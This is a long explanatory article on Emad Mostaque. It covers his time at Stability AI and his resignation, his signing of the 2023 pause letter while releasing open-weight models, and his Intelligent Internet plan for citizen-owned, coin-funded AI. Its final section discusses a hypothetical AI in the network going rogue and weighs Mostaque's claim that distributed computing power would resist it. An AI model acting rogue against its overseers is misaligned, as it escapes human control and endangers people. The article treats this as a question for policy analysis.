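# Emad Mostaque on AI risk: the pause letter, open models and decentralized AI

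## Who is Emad Mostaque, and why did he leave Stability AI?

Emad Mostaque is a British-Bangladeshi entrepreneur and former hedge-fund manager. He co-founded Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and ran it until March 2024. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs, while his company kept releasing models that anyone could download. He now runs Intelligent Internet, which builds open AI systems meant to belong to citizens.

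Mostaque studied mathematics and computer science at Oxford, then worked for hedge funds and crypto projects. He founded Stability AI with Cyrus Hodes. *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) dates the founding to 2019. In 2020 the two men also led Collective and Augmented Intelligence Against COVID-19, a project that aimed to gather data governments could use in the pandemic. Mostaque says he wants AI models to be open because the project had trouble getting access to them.

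Much of the later argument depends on what "open" means. Once trained, a model like Stable Diffusion is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fairly short program that uses them. A developer who releases open weights publishes those numbers. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run the model without asking permission, train it further on new material ("fine-tuning") and share the altered copy. The developer can't see what people do with the model or take it back. Full open source also requires the training code, the training data or enough detail to rebuild it, and a license that permits any use. With the weights alone, an outsider can change a model but can't recreate it from scratch. A closed model, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, stays on its owner's servers, where the owner can filter requests or shut it off.

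Stable Diffusion, released on 22 August 2022, was more open than a model with only public weights, but it was not fully open source. Its weights and code were public, and its training images came from a public dataset. The programmer Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, called it "completely open source" that day. Its license, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allowed commercial use, but Willison also reported that it prohibited using the model to break the law, generate false information, discriminate against people or give medical advice. Such restrictions fail the strict definition of open source. They could also be enforced only through lawsuits, not by technical means. Publishing the weights mattered much more because people could run the model on an ordinary gaming graphics card instead of needing a data center. It had just under a billion parameters, which was small at the time.

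All the download figures come from the company or from Mostaque. In his resignation statement, which Stability AI published, he took credit for "hundreds of millions of downloads". *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) quotes a figure of over 150 million, which a company spokesperson gave within days of the statement. The company was still using that figure in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024). The number of downloads may also exceed the number of users, since one person may download many versions.

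### Who made Stable Diffusion

The method came from a university group under Björn Ommer, at Heidelberg and then at LMU Munich. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures a little at a time, until it can turn pure noise into a new image. Ommer's group had the model do this on a compressed version of the picture and then expand the result. This greatly reduces the computing needed, which is why the finished model can run on a home computer. Two inventors of the method led development of the 2022 release: Robin Rombach, from the university group, and Patrick Esser, who was by then at Runway, a company that makes AI tools for creative work.

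Stability AI supplied computing power and money. The training run used 256 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for 150,000 chip-hours, or a little over three weeks of continuous running, and cost about $600,000. Stability AI also helped to fund LAION, the German nonprofit that assembled the dataset. The write-up of Mostaque's interview with Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning software, described his company's role as "community catalyst and compute provider", which seems about right for the first release. Four of the five researchers behind the original method later joined Stability AI and built the next versions there.

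### The Forbes investigation

Ommer thought the company had taken too much of the credit, and Forbes included his complaint in a June 2023 investigation based on interviews with more than 30 people. Forbes accused Mostaque of exaggerating his education, his part in Stable Diffusion and his company's partnerships. He replied on his blog, and PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) printed the accusations alongside his answers.

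Ommer told Forbes that, as far as he knew, Stability "did not even know about this thing when we created it", referring to Stable Diffusion. Mostaque answered that the company had repeatedly and publicly called itself a collaborator on the first release, alongside the Munich group and Runway. The two statements are compatible, because Ommer was talking about the invention of the method and Mostaque about the release of August 2022. But Forbes also found that the company's press releases had left out where the program came from, which would have given readers the wrong idea.

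The dispute about his degrees is minor. Mostaque had claimed a bachelor's and a master's from Oxford, which grants its graduates an MA without further coursework. When challenged, he said that he technically held neither because he had skipped his graduation ceremony, and that he had since paid £60 to receive both by post.

The business claims matter more. According to Forbes, Mostaque said Amazon gave Stability AI an 80 percent discount, but a company spokesperson said there was no special deal. Three former employees said AWS had threatened to cut off the company's access to chips over millions in unpaid bills. Mostaque described a "strategic business alliance" with Amazon and conceded "some payment timing issues", all resolved by August. A former employee later gave Mathews and Garfinkle a slightly different date, saying the company cleared its AWS backlog only once its big investors came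 in. That deal closed on 19 September 2022.

Forbes also reported that Mostaque had listed UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners when pitching to investors. UNESCO knew only of the COVID project, and the other three had no record of any partnership. PetaPixel reported that his blog post did not address this, but another account says he attributed the partnerships to that project in the post. He had also claimed to have helped create Midjourney, a rival image generator. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said Mostaque's only contribution was a "very small" donation. Mostaque said the two companies had discussed building products together, and that his pitch documents always listed Midjourney as independent.

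Some of this account rests on unnamed former staff, who may have had grudges. The best-supported parts come from Ommer, Holz and the international organizations, who all had direct knowledge and spoke on the record. In his reply, Mostaque mostly disputes the emphasis and concedes some of the facts. Hodes sued him in July 2023, alleging that Mostaque had tricked him into selling his stake before its value rose sharply. Mostaque and the company disputed the allegation. It seems fair to take Mostaque's word for what he believes and intends, but to want a second source for his claims about numbers and partnerships.

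### The money and the investors

Investors approached Stability AI quickly. Mathews and Garfinkle, who interviewed 20 investors, former employees and founders and read hundreds of pages of documents, give the fullest account. About ten days after Stable Diffusion's test launch in early August 2022, a member of the investment team at Coatue, a New York hedge fund, emailed Mostaque to introduce himself. Within another ten days, Mostaque told someone close to him that he had an offer. The round closed in September with Lightspeed Venture Partners as co-lead, raising $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Smaller investors had valued the company at $100 million weeks earlier.

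By the end of January 2023, Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on Stability AI's board, was saying that the company should hire a new chief executive, according to one person who knew of it. This was four months before the Forbes article, so the article can't have started the doubts about Mostaque, though relations got worse after it.

Stability AI's underlying problem was its running costs. In October 2023 it was spending roughly $8 million a month on bills and payroll, two people familiar with the matter told Bergen and Metz (2023) in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers*. Mostaque wrote in a since-deleted post on X that revenue was $1.2 million in August and on course for $3 million in November. Reports of revenue in early 2024 conflict. The Financial Times reported $5.4 million a month, while McKay's *Stability AI Appoints New CEO Amid Financial Struggles* cites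 a report by The Information of less than $5 million in revenue and more than $30 million in losses, apparently for the whole first quarter. A month's revenue can't exceed that of the quarter containing it, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two measure different things, such as signed contracts and recognized revenue. On either figure, monthly revenue was below the $8 million a month the company had been spending.

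In May 2023 Mostaque was trying to raise more money for the company at a $4 billion valuation, Fortune (2023) reported. Mathews and Garfinkle name three investment firms that took meetings, but write that nobody would invest on those terms. Mostaque disputes that there were formal discussions of valuation. In October the company did get just under $50 million from the chipmaker Intel, as a loan convertible into shares. At the spending and revenue that Bergen and Metz report, Intel's money alone would have lasted seven to ten months.

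That same October, investors openly turned against him. Coatue gave up its board seat on 5 October, apparently because the seat conflicted with the Intel deal. On 24 October it wrote to the company's leadership, demanding that Mostaque step down and that the company explore a sale. It also asked for details of his and other executives' pay. Lightspeed had already said it was surprised by the company's cash position and that recent figures didn't match what it had heard before. In an October letter to the board, which Forbes later reported, Lightspeed wrote that his mismanagement had "severely undermined" its confidence in him and urged the company to find a buyer. According to Bergen and Metz, Stability AI approached at least two other startups, Cohere and Jasper, although a spokesperson said it was not trying to sell.

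It is hard to say how close Stability AI came to running out of money. Prem Akkaraju, who became chief executive in June 2024, was asked about this on stage that December. Hays (2024), in *Stability AI’s new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing by*, reports that he compared the company to Apple, which was 90 days from bankruptcy in 1997, and said, "They were closer than this company was." Taken literally, this means Stability AI never had less than 90 days left, but Akkaraju gave no cash figure and didn't say which month he meant.

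### Two accounts of the resignation

Stability AI announced late on Friday 22 March 2024 that Mostaque had resigned as chief executive and left the board "to pursue decentralized AI". He wrote on X overnight that we are "not going to beat centralised AI with more centralised AI", as quoted by Silicon Republic, and added that his shares carried a majority of the votes and full control of the board. SiliconANGLE's *Emad Mostaque resigns as CEO of troubled generative AI startup Stability AI* (2024) quotes another of his posts: "The concentration of power in AI is bad for us all." By this account, he left voluntarily to work on a problem he thought more important.

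Press reports gave a different account. Metz and Bergen reported that Mostaque resigned after a series of quarrels with investors and departures of senior staff. Rombach and two of his co-inventors, Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, had left just before him, in the same week according to VentureBeat. Over the previous year the company had also lost its vice presidents for product, engineering, research and development, and applied machine learning. Its head of audio quit in protest at the use of copyrighted work for training. On this account, Mostaque left because he had run out of money, allies and leading researchers at about the same time.

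The two accounts agree on more than their headlines suggest, and in neither did the board dismiss him. Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that he couldn't be removed because he held a majority of the votes. He did stay for five months after Coatue demanded that he go, which supports this, so "it was my decision" is very likely true. But his investors could still make the job close to impossible. Stability was spending far more than it earned and needed new funding to pay its cloud bills, and once Coatue's letter had leaked, a new backer had good reason to stay away.

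He nearly admitted this himself. In an email to Mathews and Garfinkle, he wrote that "there are better CEOs than me to scale a business" and that he had been thinking about leaving for about a month. He would not discuss the break with Coatue and Lightspeed. A former employee recalled that, well before he stepped down, Mostaque had sometimes told investors he would.

His stated motive, decentralizing AI, was probably sincere too. He discussed decentralization in his Weights & Biases interview while he was still running the company, and he went on to work on it after he left. But he held a majority of the votes at Stability AI, which made the company itself a case of concentrated power. According to the announcement, he gave up two posts, but it does not mention his shares.

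Charles King, an outside analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, tried to combine the two accounts. He guessed that investors or the board wanted to sell to a much larger company, and that Mostaque quit rather than see his open-model company acquired by one. But King had no inside knowledge, and the two buyers that Bergen and Metz name were both startups.

Later events favor the press account. Within about three months of Mostaque's departure, the company had a new chief executive and roughly $80 million in new money. Reuters' *Cash-strapped Stability AI raises $80 million with new CEO and board* (2024) lists Coatue and Lightspeed among the investors. In October 2023 Coatue had demanded that Mostaque step down, and Lightspeed had complained of his mismanagement and urged a sale. His departure wasn't the only change, since the new management also made deals that cleared the company's debts, but the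 two firms seem to have lost faith in him more than in the company. Both accounts are probably true. Investor pressure best explains why he left in March 2024, and his views on decentralization explain what he chose to do next.

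## Did signing the pause letter conflict with releasing open models?

Three weeks after the pause letter was published with Mostaque's signature, Stability AI released a language model that anyone could download. The release did not come close to breaking the letter's terms. But the letter also warned about a race between labs and about systems nobody can control, and an open-model company is harder to reconcile with those concerns.

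### What the signers asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the letter on 29 March 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, two weeks earlier. The signers asked all labs to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by all the key developers, and imposed by governments if the labs couldn't agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signers also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

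The pause letter said it was not calling for "a pause on AI development in general". Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) set the limits more exactly. Research could continue, and so could the use of systems already on the market. The request applied to "a very small pool of actors" able to train anything above GPT-4's level. The letter didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4", so the institute suggested using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a proxy. A pause could then apply to every training run above some threshold, though the institute didn't name one.

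### How big were Stability AI's models?

Stability AI launched StableLM, the first in a planned series of language models, on 19 April 2023. It came in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases open-source language model* (2023) reported plans for versions with 15 to 65 billion.

A standard rule of thumb is that training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Stability AI advertised a dataset of 1.5 trillion tokens. One full pass through it with a 7-billion-parameter model would take 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP.

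The company used less. Its launch-week project page, Stability AI's *StableLM* (2023), gives 800 billion training tokens for both models. A later version of the page gives the larger model's exact parameter count, about 7.9 billion. These figures bring the total down to about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 500 times as much.

The same calculation works for the company's other language models of that year. For the two larger versions the company had announced, the table assumes training on the full 1.5 trillion tokens.

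| Model | Date (2023) | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 3B | 19 April | 3.6 billion | 0.8 trillion | 1.7 × 10²² | 1,200 times as much |
| StableLM 7B | 19 April | 7.9 billion | 0.8 trillion | 3.8 × 10²² | 560 times as much |
| StableLM 7B, version 2 | 5 August | 6.9 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.5 × 10²² | 460 times as much |
| StableLM-3B-4E1T | 29 September | 2.8 billion | 4 trillion | 6.7 × 10²² | 310 times as much |
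| StableLM 65B | listed as in progress | 65 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 36 times as much |
| StableLM 175B | planned | 175 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 13 times as much |

Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-4's compute low-precision because OpenAI never published the details. Even if the true figure were ten times lower, GPT-4 would still have used about 30 times as much compute as the largest model Stability AI finished in this series that year. The 175-billion-parameter version would also have stayed under the letter's threshold, and neither it nor the 65-billion version appears in the later list of released models.

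Compute is only a proxy for capability, but StableLM's test scores were also low. In Stability AI's own comparison, the first 7-billion-parameter StableLM averaged 44.6 percent over ten standard tests, while Pythia, an older open model with about a third as many parameters, averaged 51.3 percent. StableVicuna, which the company released on 28 April, was a 13-billion-parameter Meta model with extra training. Epoch AI reports that even the later image model Stable Diffusion 3 took less than 10²³ FLOP to train.

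So Stability AI kept within the letter's terms, because the pause Mostaque had asked for didn't cover any of its work. The company kept training models in the six months after the letter's publication. According to Stability AI, training of the September model began on 23 August and ran for about 30 days on 256 Nvidia chips.

### His reasons, then and later

When the letter came out, Mostaque wrote on Twitter that he didn't agree with everything in it, but that the speed of the race was "not safe for something the creators consider as potentially an existential risk", Semafor reported. He added, "Time to take a breath, coordinate and carry on." He made the same argument to WIRED for its article *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. He said that the people building these systems had themselves called them a possible threat to humanity and had "no plan to totally mitigate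 these risks", and that it was time to "put commercial priorities to the side".

Both statements depend on what other people believed. If the leading labs think their product might be an existential threat, they shouldn't be racing to build it. Mostaque could hold that view without sharing their fear, and it didn't apply to his own company, Stability AI, which described its work in the StableLM announcement as "not a quest for god-like intelligence".

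He gave a different emphasis in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Shapira, *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*. "First of all, I needed a break," he said, because it was all "too much". More than that, "there was no discussion" of the subject. The second reason fits what he wrote in 2023 about coordinating, but the first is new and a little odd, since a pause on models above GPT-4's level would not have interrupted anyone's work at Stability AI. Perhaps he meant a rest from the pace of everyone else's releases.

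If Mostaque mainly wanted discussion, the letter was more successful at producing that than a pause. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected the companies to stop. He still considered the letter a success because it had made it socially acceptable to talk about the danger. The idea of slowing down has also persisted. In July 2026, Democracy Now! reported that over 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI firms had asked the US government to back tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development, though Mostaque now thinks it is too late for a pause.

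He also told Shapira that he thought he was the only AI chief executive to sign apart from Elon Musk, who announced an AI company in July 2023. But Connor Leahy, who ran the AI lab Conjecture, signed too, and *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023) names him alongside Mostaque, so Mostaque slightly overstated how alone he was. Other AI chief executives may also have signed, since the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives of all kinds among the early signers. In May 2023 Mostaque had been more careful, calling himself "one of the few" in the AI industry.

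The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists call for a halt* (2023) called Mostaque "a more surprising inclusion" than Musk among the letter's signatories and described his company as a partner of Amazon and a competitor of OpenAI. The surprise seems to have been about his business interests, with no mention of open weights. In the same article, the Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann accused Musk, not Mostaque, of hypocrisy over Tesla's self-driving cars.

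### Did he want time to catch up?

A pause that binds only the leading AI developers might help those behind them. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi listed among the reasonable objections to the letter that it could let competitors catch up with OpenAI. The suspicion that Mostaque signed for this reason is a hypothesis based on his circumstances.

Those circumstances look suggestive. Stability AI competed with OpenAI in images and was about to compete in text. StableLM appeared three weeks after the letter, so the company was very likely already working on it when he signed. He was also trying to raise money at a $4 billion valuation by May, and investors might have liked a market in which the leader had paused.

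The pause would have been a poor way to catch up, however. Stability AI was short of money, and its best language model had used less than a five-hundredth of GPT-4's compute, so it couldn't have closed the gap in six months. Meanwhile, OpenAI would have kept selling GPT-4. It could also have gone on collecting data and refining its existing models, as thezvi pointed out, and its spokesperson told WIRED that it wasn't training GPT-5 anyway. Nor would the pause have affected image generation, Stability AI's strongest business. In a survey that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI identified no image generator trained with even half of GPT-4's compute, so OpenAI could have kept improving DALL-E.

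A better explanation is that signing required no sacrifice from him, because he asked others to set aside commercial priorities and had none of his own to give up. He may still have been sincere, but his signature is weak evidence of how much he would sacrifice for safety. It also had some value as a credential, and he mentioned it in the first sentence of the second paragraph when he wrote to the US Senate in May.

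### Weights that nobody can take back

It is harder to say whether a person can share the letter's worries and still give models away. The signers feared an "out-of-control race" to build systems that no one can "understand, predict, or reliably control". Publishing a model's weights directly affects control, because nobody can recall them if a danger turns up later. Stability AI had already faced a mild version of this problem when people used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic pictures of real people.

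Thezvi favors focusing on training because models are much harder to control afterwards. Training a big model is slow and expensive and needs specialized equipment, so a government or a group of labs has some chance of limiting it. He saw "relatively little hope" of controlling what people build on GPT-4, and "almost none for something like [Meta's language model] Llama that is in the wild". The signers also asked for systems "to track model leaks", which was an odd request for Mostaque to endorse because his company published its weights on purpose.

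Other critics thought the letter had missed this. Fast Company Middle East noted that much generative AI was already available through open-source models, which could spread the technology further without addressing safety. It also quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who called the proposed moratorium "just plain puzzling" because it did nothing about the apps and plugins through which the public uses these models.

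Tegmark, who organized the letter, saw open release as part of the problem and firmly opposed it for the most dangerous models. In the September interview he urged governments to act on open-source AI. "Dangerous technology should not be open source," he said, whether it is "bio-weapons or software". The Decoder reported that he called for strict control and likened sharing open models to handing out blueprints for biological weapons. That summary is a bit stronger than his quoted words, which don't specify which models count as dangerous. He gave the interview six months after Mostaque signed, so signing did not commit Mostaque to this view.

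### The case for openness as safety

Mostaque argued the opposite in a submission he signed, which Stability AI (2023) sent to a US Senate subcommittee on 13 May. The company argued that the public may have to trust the developer of a closed model about how it works and what could go wrong, while researchers and authorities can test an open model themselves, look for new risks and develop fixes. It added that hospitals, banks and government agencies can adapt an open model without sending private data to a supplier or depending on a handful of companies.

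Some of this is consistent with the letter. The signers wanted labs to make existing systems more "interpretable" and "transparent", and outside researchers can study a model's inner workings far better when they have its weights. The signers also wrote that decisions about humanity's future "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Jeremy Howard, of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, independently raised a similar worry in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), where he argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably backfire by concentrating power. But he was arguing against controls, and the signers had asked for several. Mostaque wanted openness and some of the oversight the letter called for.

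The submission is weakest on what happens after release. Stability AI said it filtered unsafe images out of the training data, filtered what users made on its own hosted services, labeled images generated there, and forbade abuse in its license. Of these safeguards, only the data filtering is built into a downloaded model, and a user can undo part of it by training the model on new pictures. The company also said that customizing a model or connecting it to other systems can make it riskier, and open weights let anyone do both.

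Stability AI's praise for competition was also in tension with the letter. The company told the senators that "robust competition is driving rapid improvements" in AI, about six weeks after Mostaque had called for everyone to take a breath. He could reply that the signers objected to a race toward ever-larger models, while his company competed on small and cheap ones. That distinction is fair, but cheap open models also push the big labs to keep ahead.

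His position is consistent because it depends on model size. The company conceded to the Senate that larger models may carry a greater risk of misuse or weaponization, and that "extremely powerful models may require additional safeguards". It suggested that cloud providers might report very large training runs, and that developers of the riskiest models might have to follow information security rules. Those security rules would make little sense for weights that anyone can download. So in 2023 Mostaque wanted small models to be openly available and the largest ones to be more closely guarded, which is consistent with the letter and not so far from Tegmark's view.

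Separating safe models from dangerous ones by size only works if small models stay harmless, and Mostaque gave no figure for where the danger begins. In 2026 he told Shapira that a model with 27 billion parameters now matched the frontier of the previous summer, and that this was about as much as anyone needs "to do just about anything". If he is right, size is a poor guide to danger. A size limit set in 2023 would have to keep falling, and nobody can recall the weights already published below it.

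### The extinction statement

Later in May 2023 Mostaque signed a second public warning, written by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Its single sentence said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of executives and academics also signed. According to Shapira, Mostaque called it the minimum viable statement on existential risk.

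The May statement on extinction risk doesn't mention pauses, training compute or open weights, so it can't conflict with releasing a model in the way the March letter might have. Signing it is better evidence of Mostaque's own beliefs, though. In March he had pointed to what the creators of these systems feared. The Senate submission, a couple of weeks before the May statement, dealt mostly with everyday harms such as fraud, disinformation and bias. By the end of May he had endorsed the concern about extinction himself, and he continued to publish model weights.

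## What is his plan for decentralized AI, and would it make AI safer?

When Mostaque left Stability AI, he said that nobody would beat centralized AI with more centralized AI. He proposes a network of AI systems that citizens would own and a new digital currency would fund. The argument for this network is mostly about who holds power over AI, and it gives much less reason to think the network would protect people from an AI that nobody controls.

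### The argument against another AI company

Pieced together from his interviews, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems will soon teach children, manage people's health and advise governments.
2. The few companies that own these systems have to make money, so where their interests and the public's conflict, the systems will serve the owners.
3. A new company of the same kind would need the same investors, chips and revenue, and would end up with the same incentives.
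4. So the public has to own and govern the AI it depends on.

The second step is plausible, but the problem it describes isn't always serious. Hospitals buy from profit-making suppliers, and a hospital that dislikes one can switch to another. In a September 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*, Mostaque answered that people who have put their whole lives into ChatGPT won't switch. His evidence for the third step is his own company, Stability AI. He told The Sequence, an AI newsletter, that it had copied the corporate model of the large players as it grew, and that an arms race of giant funding rounds and hiring followed. This is one case, but his quarrels with his investors make it fairly good evidence.

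The conclusion needs more support, because a government could instead regulate the companies, or a nonprofit could run the public's AI. Mostaque doubts that regulation will work and doesn't want governments in control either. In Axios' *Decentralizers look to break giants' hold over AI* (2024), he warned that once a government embraces centralized technology, "it's very hard to decentralize it". But a company owned by citizens would still have managers and bills, so it would have some of the incentives he objects to.

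It also matters what the plan would decentralize. Mostaque can't mean only open weights, because Stability AI had already published weights while he held a majority of the votes. Open weights let users leave a supplier, but somebody still has to pay for the next model. Computing power is harder to decentralize. Anyone can run a small model at home, but the chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results, and slow links between distant sites delay them. Mostaque conceded to The Sequence that decentralized training of full models "will always lag behind centralised clusters". He expected a few large players to supply the base models and everyone else to adapt them.

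That leaves ownership and governance. Ownership determines who gets the profits, but a citizen with one share among tens of millions has almost no say in how the company behaves. The argument depends mainly on governance, meaning who decides what a system may do and whose interests it serves.

### From Schelling AI to Intelligent Internet

Mostaque's first attempt was Schelling AI, in 2024. The company would use ideas from cryptocurrency to pay for open AI in health, education and government. He told The Sequence that the Bitcoin network used about 160 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 350 for all the world's data centers. If strangers would build that much hardware to earn bitcoin, perhaps they would build it for public AI to earn another currency.

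He soon had doubts about the field. In the same interview he said he had moved from "decentralised" to "distributed" AI, because many crypto projects wanted decentralization for its own sake and relied on speculation. South Africa Today's *Unleashing the power of decentralised AI* described him as Schelling AI's chief executive at a 2024 conference. It is unclear what became of the company. When he told Shapira what he did after Stability AI, his account skipped to Intelligent Internet, which has adopted most of Schelling AI's ideas.

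### The Master Plan

Mostaque published the plan for Intelligent Internet on 24 July 2025, according to IQ.wiki's *Intelligent Internet*. His *Master Plan* has four parts: a currency, a personal AI for everyone, a way for the AIs to work together, and a base of open data. His *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper* describes the engineering.

The currency is called Foundation Coin, and the network would issue it through a method called Proof of Benefit. A computer operator does useful work, such as answering people's questions with an open model, training a model or cleaning a dataset. The operator then produces a signed receipt with a score from an automatic test. If the score is high enough and the other operators agree, the network adds a block to its ledger and creates new coins.

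Bitcoin's puzzles are easy to check because an answer is either right or wrong. It is much harder to establish whether a chatbot helped a cancer patient. Operators would in effect earn coins for passing tests, so they would have good reason to tune their systems to the tests. Mostaque's plan lets a rival challenge a receipt. Software agents then rerun the check, and a cheat loses part of its deposit. That should catch forged work, but not work that scores well and helps nobody. When Shapira asked whether babysitting a neighbor would earn a coin, Mostaque said "eventually", but that at the start "it's just pure computation".

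There would be 21 million coins, as with Bitcoin, with an initial reward of 50 per block. Mostaque writes that the reward halves twice as fast as Bitcoin's so that broad ownership can form early. But by his own figures it halves every 210,000 blocks, the same interval as Bitcoin's, so coins would be issued faster only if blocks were produced faster. Half of the coins (50 × 210,000, or 10.5 million) would be issued before the first halving. At launch, a share would go to a common treasury, and only twelve operators could earn the rest. A fast schedule would therefore favor the earliest operators, which seems the opposite of what he wants.

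Mostaque would fund public AI by selling coins. He told The Cognitive Revolution that all the proceeds would buy computing for causes such as cancer research, and that buyers could choose the cause. When its host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether a buyer could later exchange the coin for computing, Mostaque talked about trust and good works but described no right to redeem anything. In the whitepaper he calls each coin "collateralized by a verifiable slice of cognition", but the computer has finished that work before the coin exists, and the holder has no claim on it. The coin is worth whatever the next buyer will pay, and a fall in its price would shrink the budget for public AI.

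The rest of the plan is more conventional:

- **A personal agent.** Everyone could have one open-source AI assistant, with a free daily allowance of computing. Users would hold the cryptographic keys themselves, so no company could hand over their data. The assistant would normally use open models but could call a closed one if the user had an account.
- **Common Ground.** This is a protocol for teams of agents. The user's own agent plans a project, coordinating agents divide it up, and short-lived workers do the pieces. Every step goes into a log, so that a person can check afterwards who did what.
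- **Open datasets.** The network would record a digital fingerprint of each dataset and model. Anyone could then check that nobody had tampered with them. Most of the data would be public, though private medical records, for example, could stay encrypted.

### Who would run it?

The operators in the whitepaper are "National Champions", which Mostaque now calls state champions. Each would be a local AI company owned by the citizens and run like a utility. It would provide the free assistants, earn coins for doing so and sell them to buy more computers. In September 2025 he suggested valuing each company at a dollar and giving all the equity away.

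Twelve champions would start the network, and the long-term aim is one for every nation. A block becomes final when champions with two-thirds of the deposited coins sign it, so if the deposits were equal, any eight of the twelve could finalize one. Power would be more spread out than it was at Stability AI under Mostaque, but this is far from public control. Later a fifteen-seat council would take over many of the settings. Each seat would be an AI agent that analyzes proposals and votes, with people signing the final decision, which is an odd arrangement for a project that is supposed to protect human agency.

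Mostaque also wants to advise governments directly. SAGE, the Sovereign AI Governance Engine, would let officials test a policy's likely effects before adopting it, or ask what a new technology means for their country. FII Institute (2025), a Saudi-based nonprofit with an investment arm, announced SAGE in Riyadh in October 2025. The institute planned an early version for the G20 meeting that November and a full public launch at its 2026 conference.

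### What has he delivered?

Intelligent Internet has released a fair amount of software. It lists medical and search models, a dataset for training models to reason, tools for searching scientific papers, the Common Ground software and II-Agent, an assistant that writes code, does research and makes slides. II-Agent opened to the public on the day of the SAGE announcement. The company later released a finished version and reported a score of 61.8 percent on Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The list also includes two physics papers and Factory, a tool for making videos and music, although Mostaque told Shapira he had decided to "let other people do the media side".

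Much of this depends on the companies he wants to get away from. The hosted version of II-Agent's chat feature came with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the hosted paper-search tool ran on Google's Gemini 3. That fits his prediction that a few large players would supply the base models. So far he has mostly opened up the software around the models.

The plan's main institutions are missing. Mostaque told Shapira that "dozens of nations" had already lined up for SAGE, that the first few dozen institutions would have it around June 2026, and that everything would be open source in September. There is no clear public evidence that either the June rollout or the September open-source release happened. The company's releases up to May 2026 included no SAGE launch, no state champion and no coin. *Intelligent Internet*, a profile online in April, described the project as pre-launch,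 with "no chain, no token", but credited it with nine models and 20 datasets.

#### The medical model

Mostaque also told Shapira that "last summer" his company had trained a model with seven billion parameters that "outperformed GPT-5 and all human doctors". The published results don't support this.

The closest match is II-Medical-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Its model card reports a score of 40 percent on HealthBench, a test in which doctors write the criteria for a good answer to a realistic health question. The company called that comparable to o1 and GPT-4.5, two older OpenAI models. Intelligent Internet's *II-Medical-8B-1706* (2025) reports 46.8 percent for an improved version, built on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and compares it with MedGemma-27B, a Google medical model over three times its size. This is a good result for a model that runs on a home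 computer, but the improved version came out on 16 June 2025, before GPT-5 was released.

HealthBench measures a model against a list of criteria, not against a doctor's answer, so a score also doesn't show that the model beats doctors. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a more direct test, in which physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access and a separate panel of physicians compared them with the model's. Mostaque could have an unpublished model and an unpublished test in mind. In September 2025, though, he said the eight-billion-parameter model beat human doctors but "we don't think it's good enough yet", and a repost of its card, *II-Medical-8B-1706 GGUF Models*, includes a warning that it is not suitable for medical use.

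### Would the network stop a rogue AI?

Shapira worried that even if the whole plan were built, and the network were democratic and well run, the AI inside it could still be "one command away from going rogue". Mostaque replied by comparing the network to Bitcoin. He said that an attacker needs roughly as much computing power as the whole Bitcoin network to disrupt it, and that an AI trying to do lasting damage would likewise "probably" have to overcome the computing power of his network of agents.

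Bitcoin is a shared list of payments with no bank in charge. Computers called miners collect new payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle that takes a huge number of guesses. The winner adds the block to the chain, and everyone accepts the chain with the most work behind it. To reverse an old payment, an attacker must redo the puzzle for that block and every later one, while the honest miners keep extending the real chain. If the attacker has a share *q* of the computing power, with *q* below one half, and starts *z* blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is

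(*q* / (1 − *q*))^*z*

An attacker who has a quarter of the computing power and is six blocks behind has a (1/3)⁶ chance of catching up, or about 1 in 730. An attacker with more than half the power will always catch up eventually.

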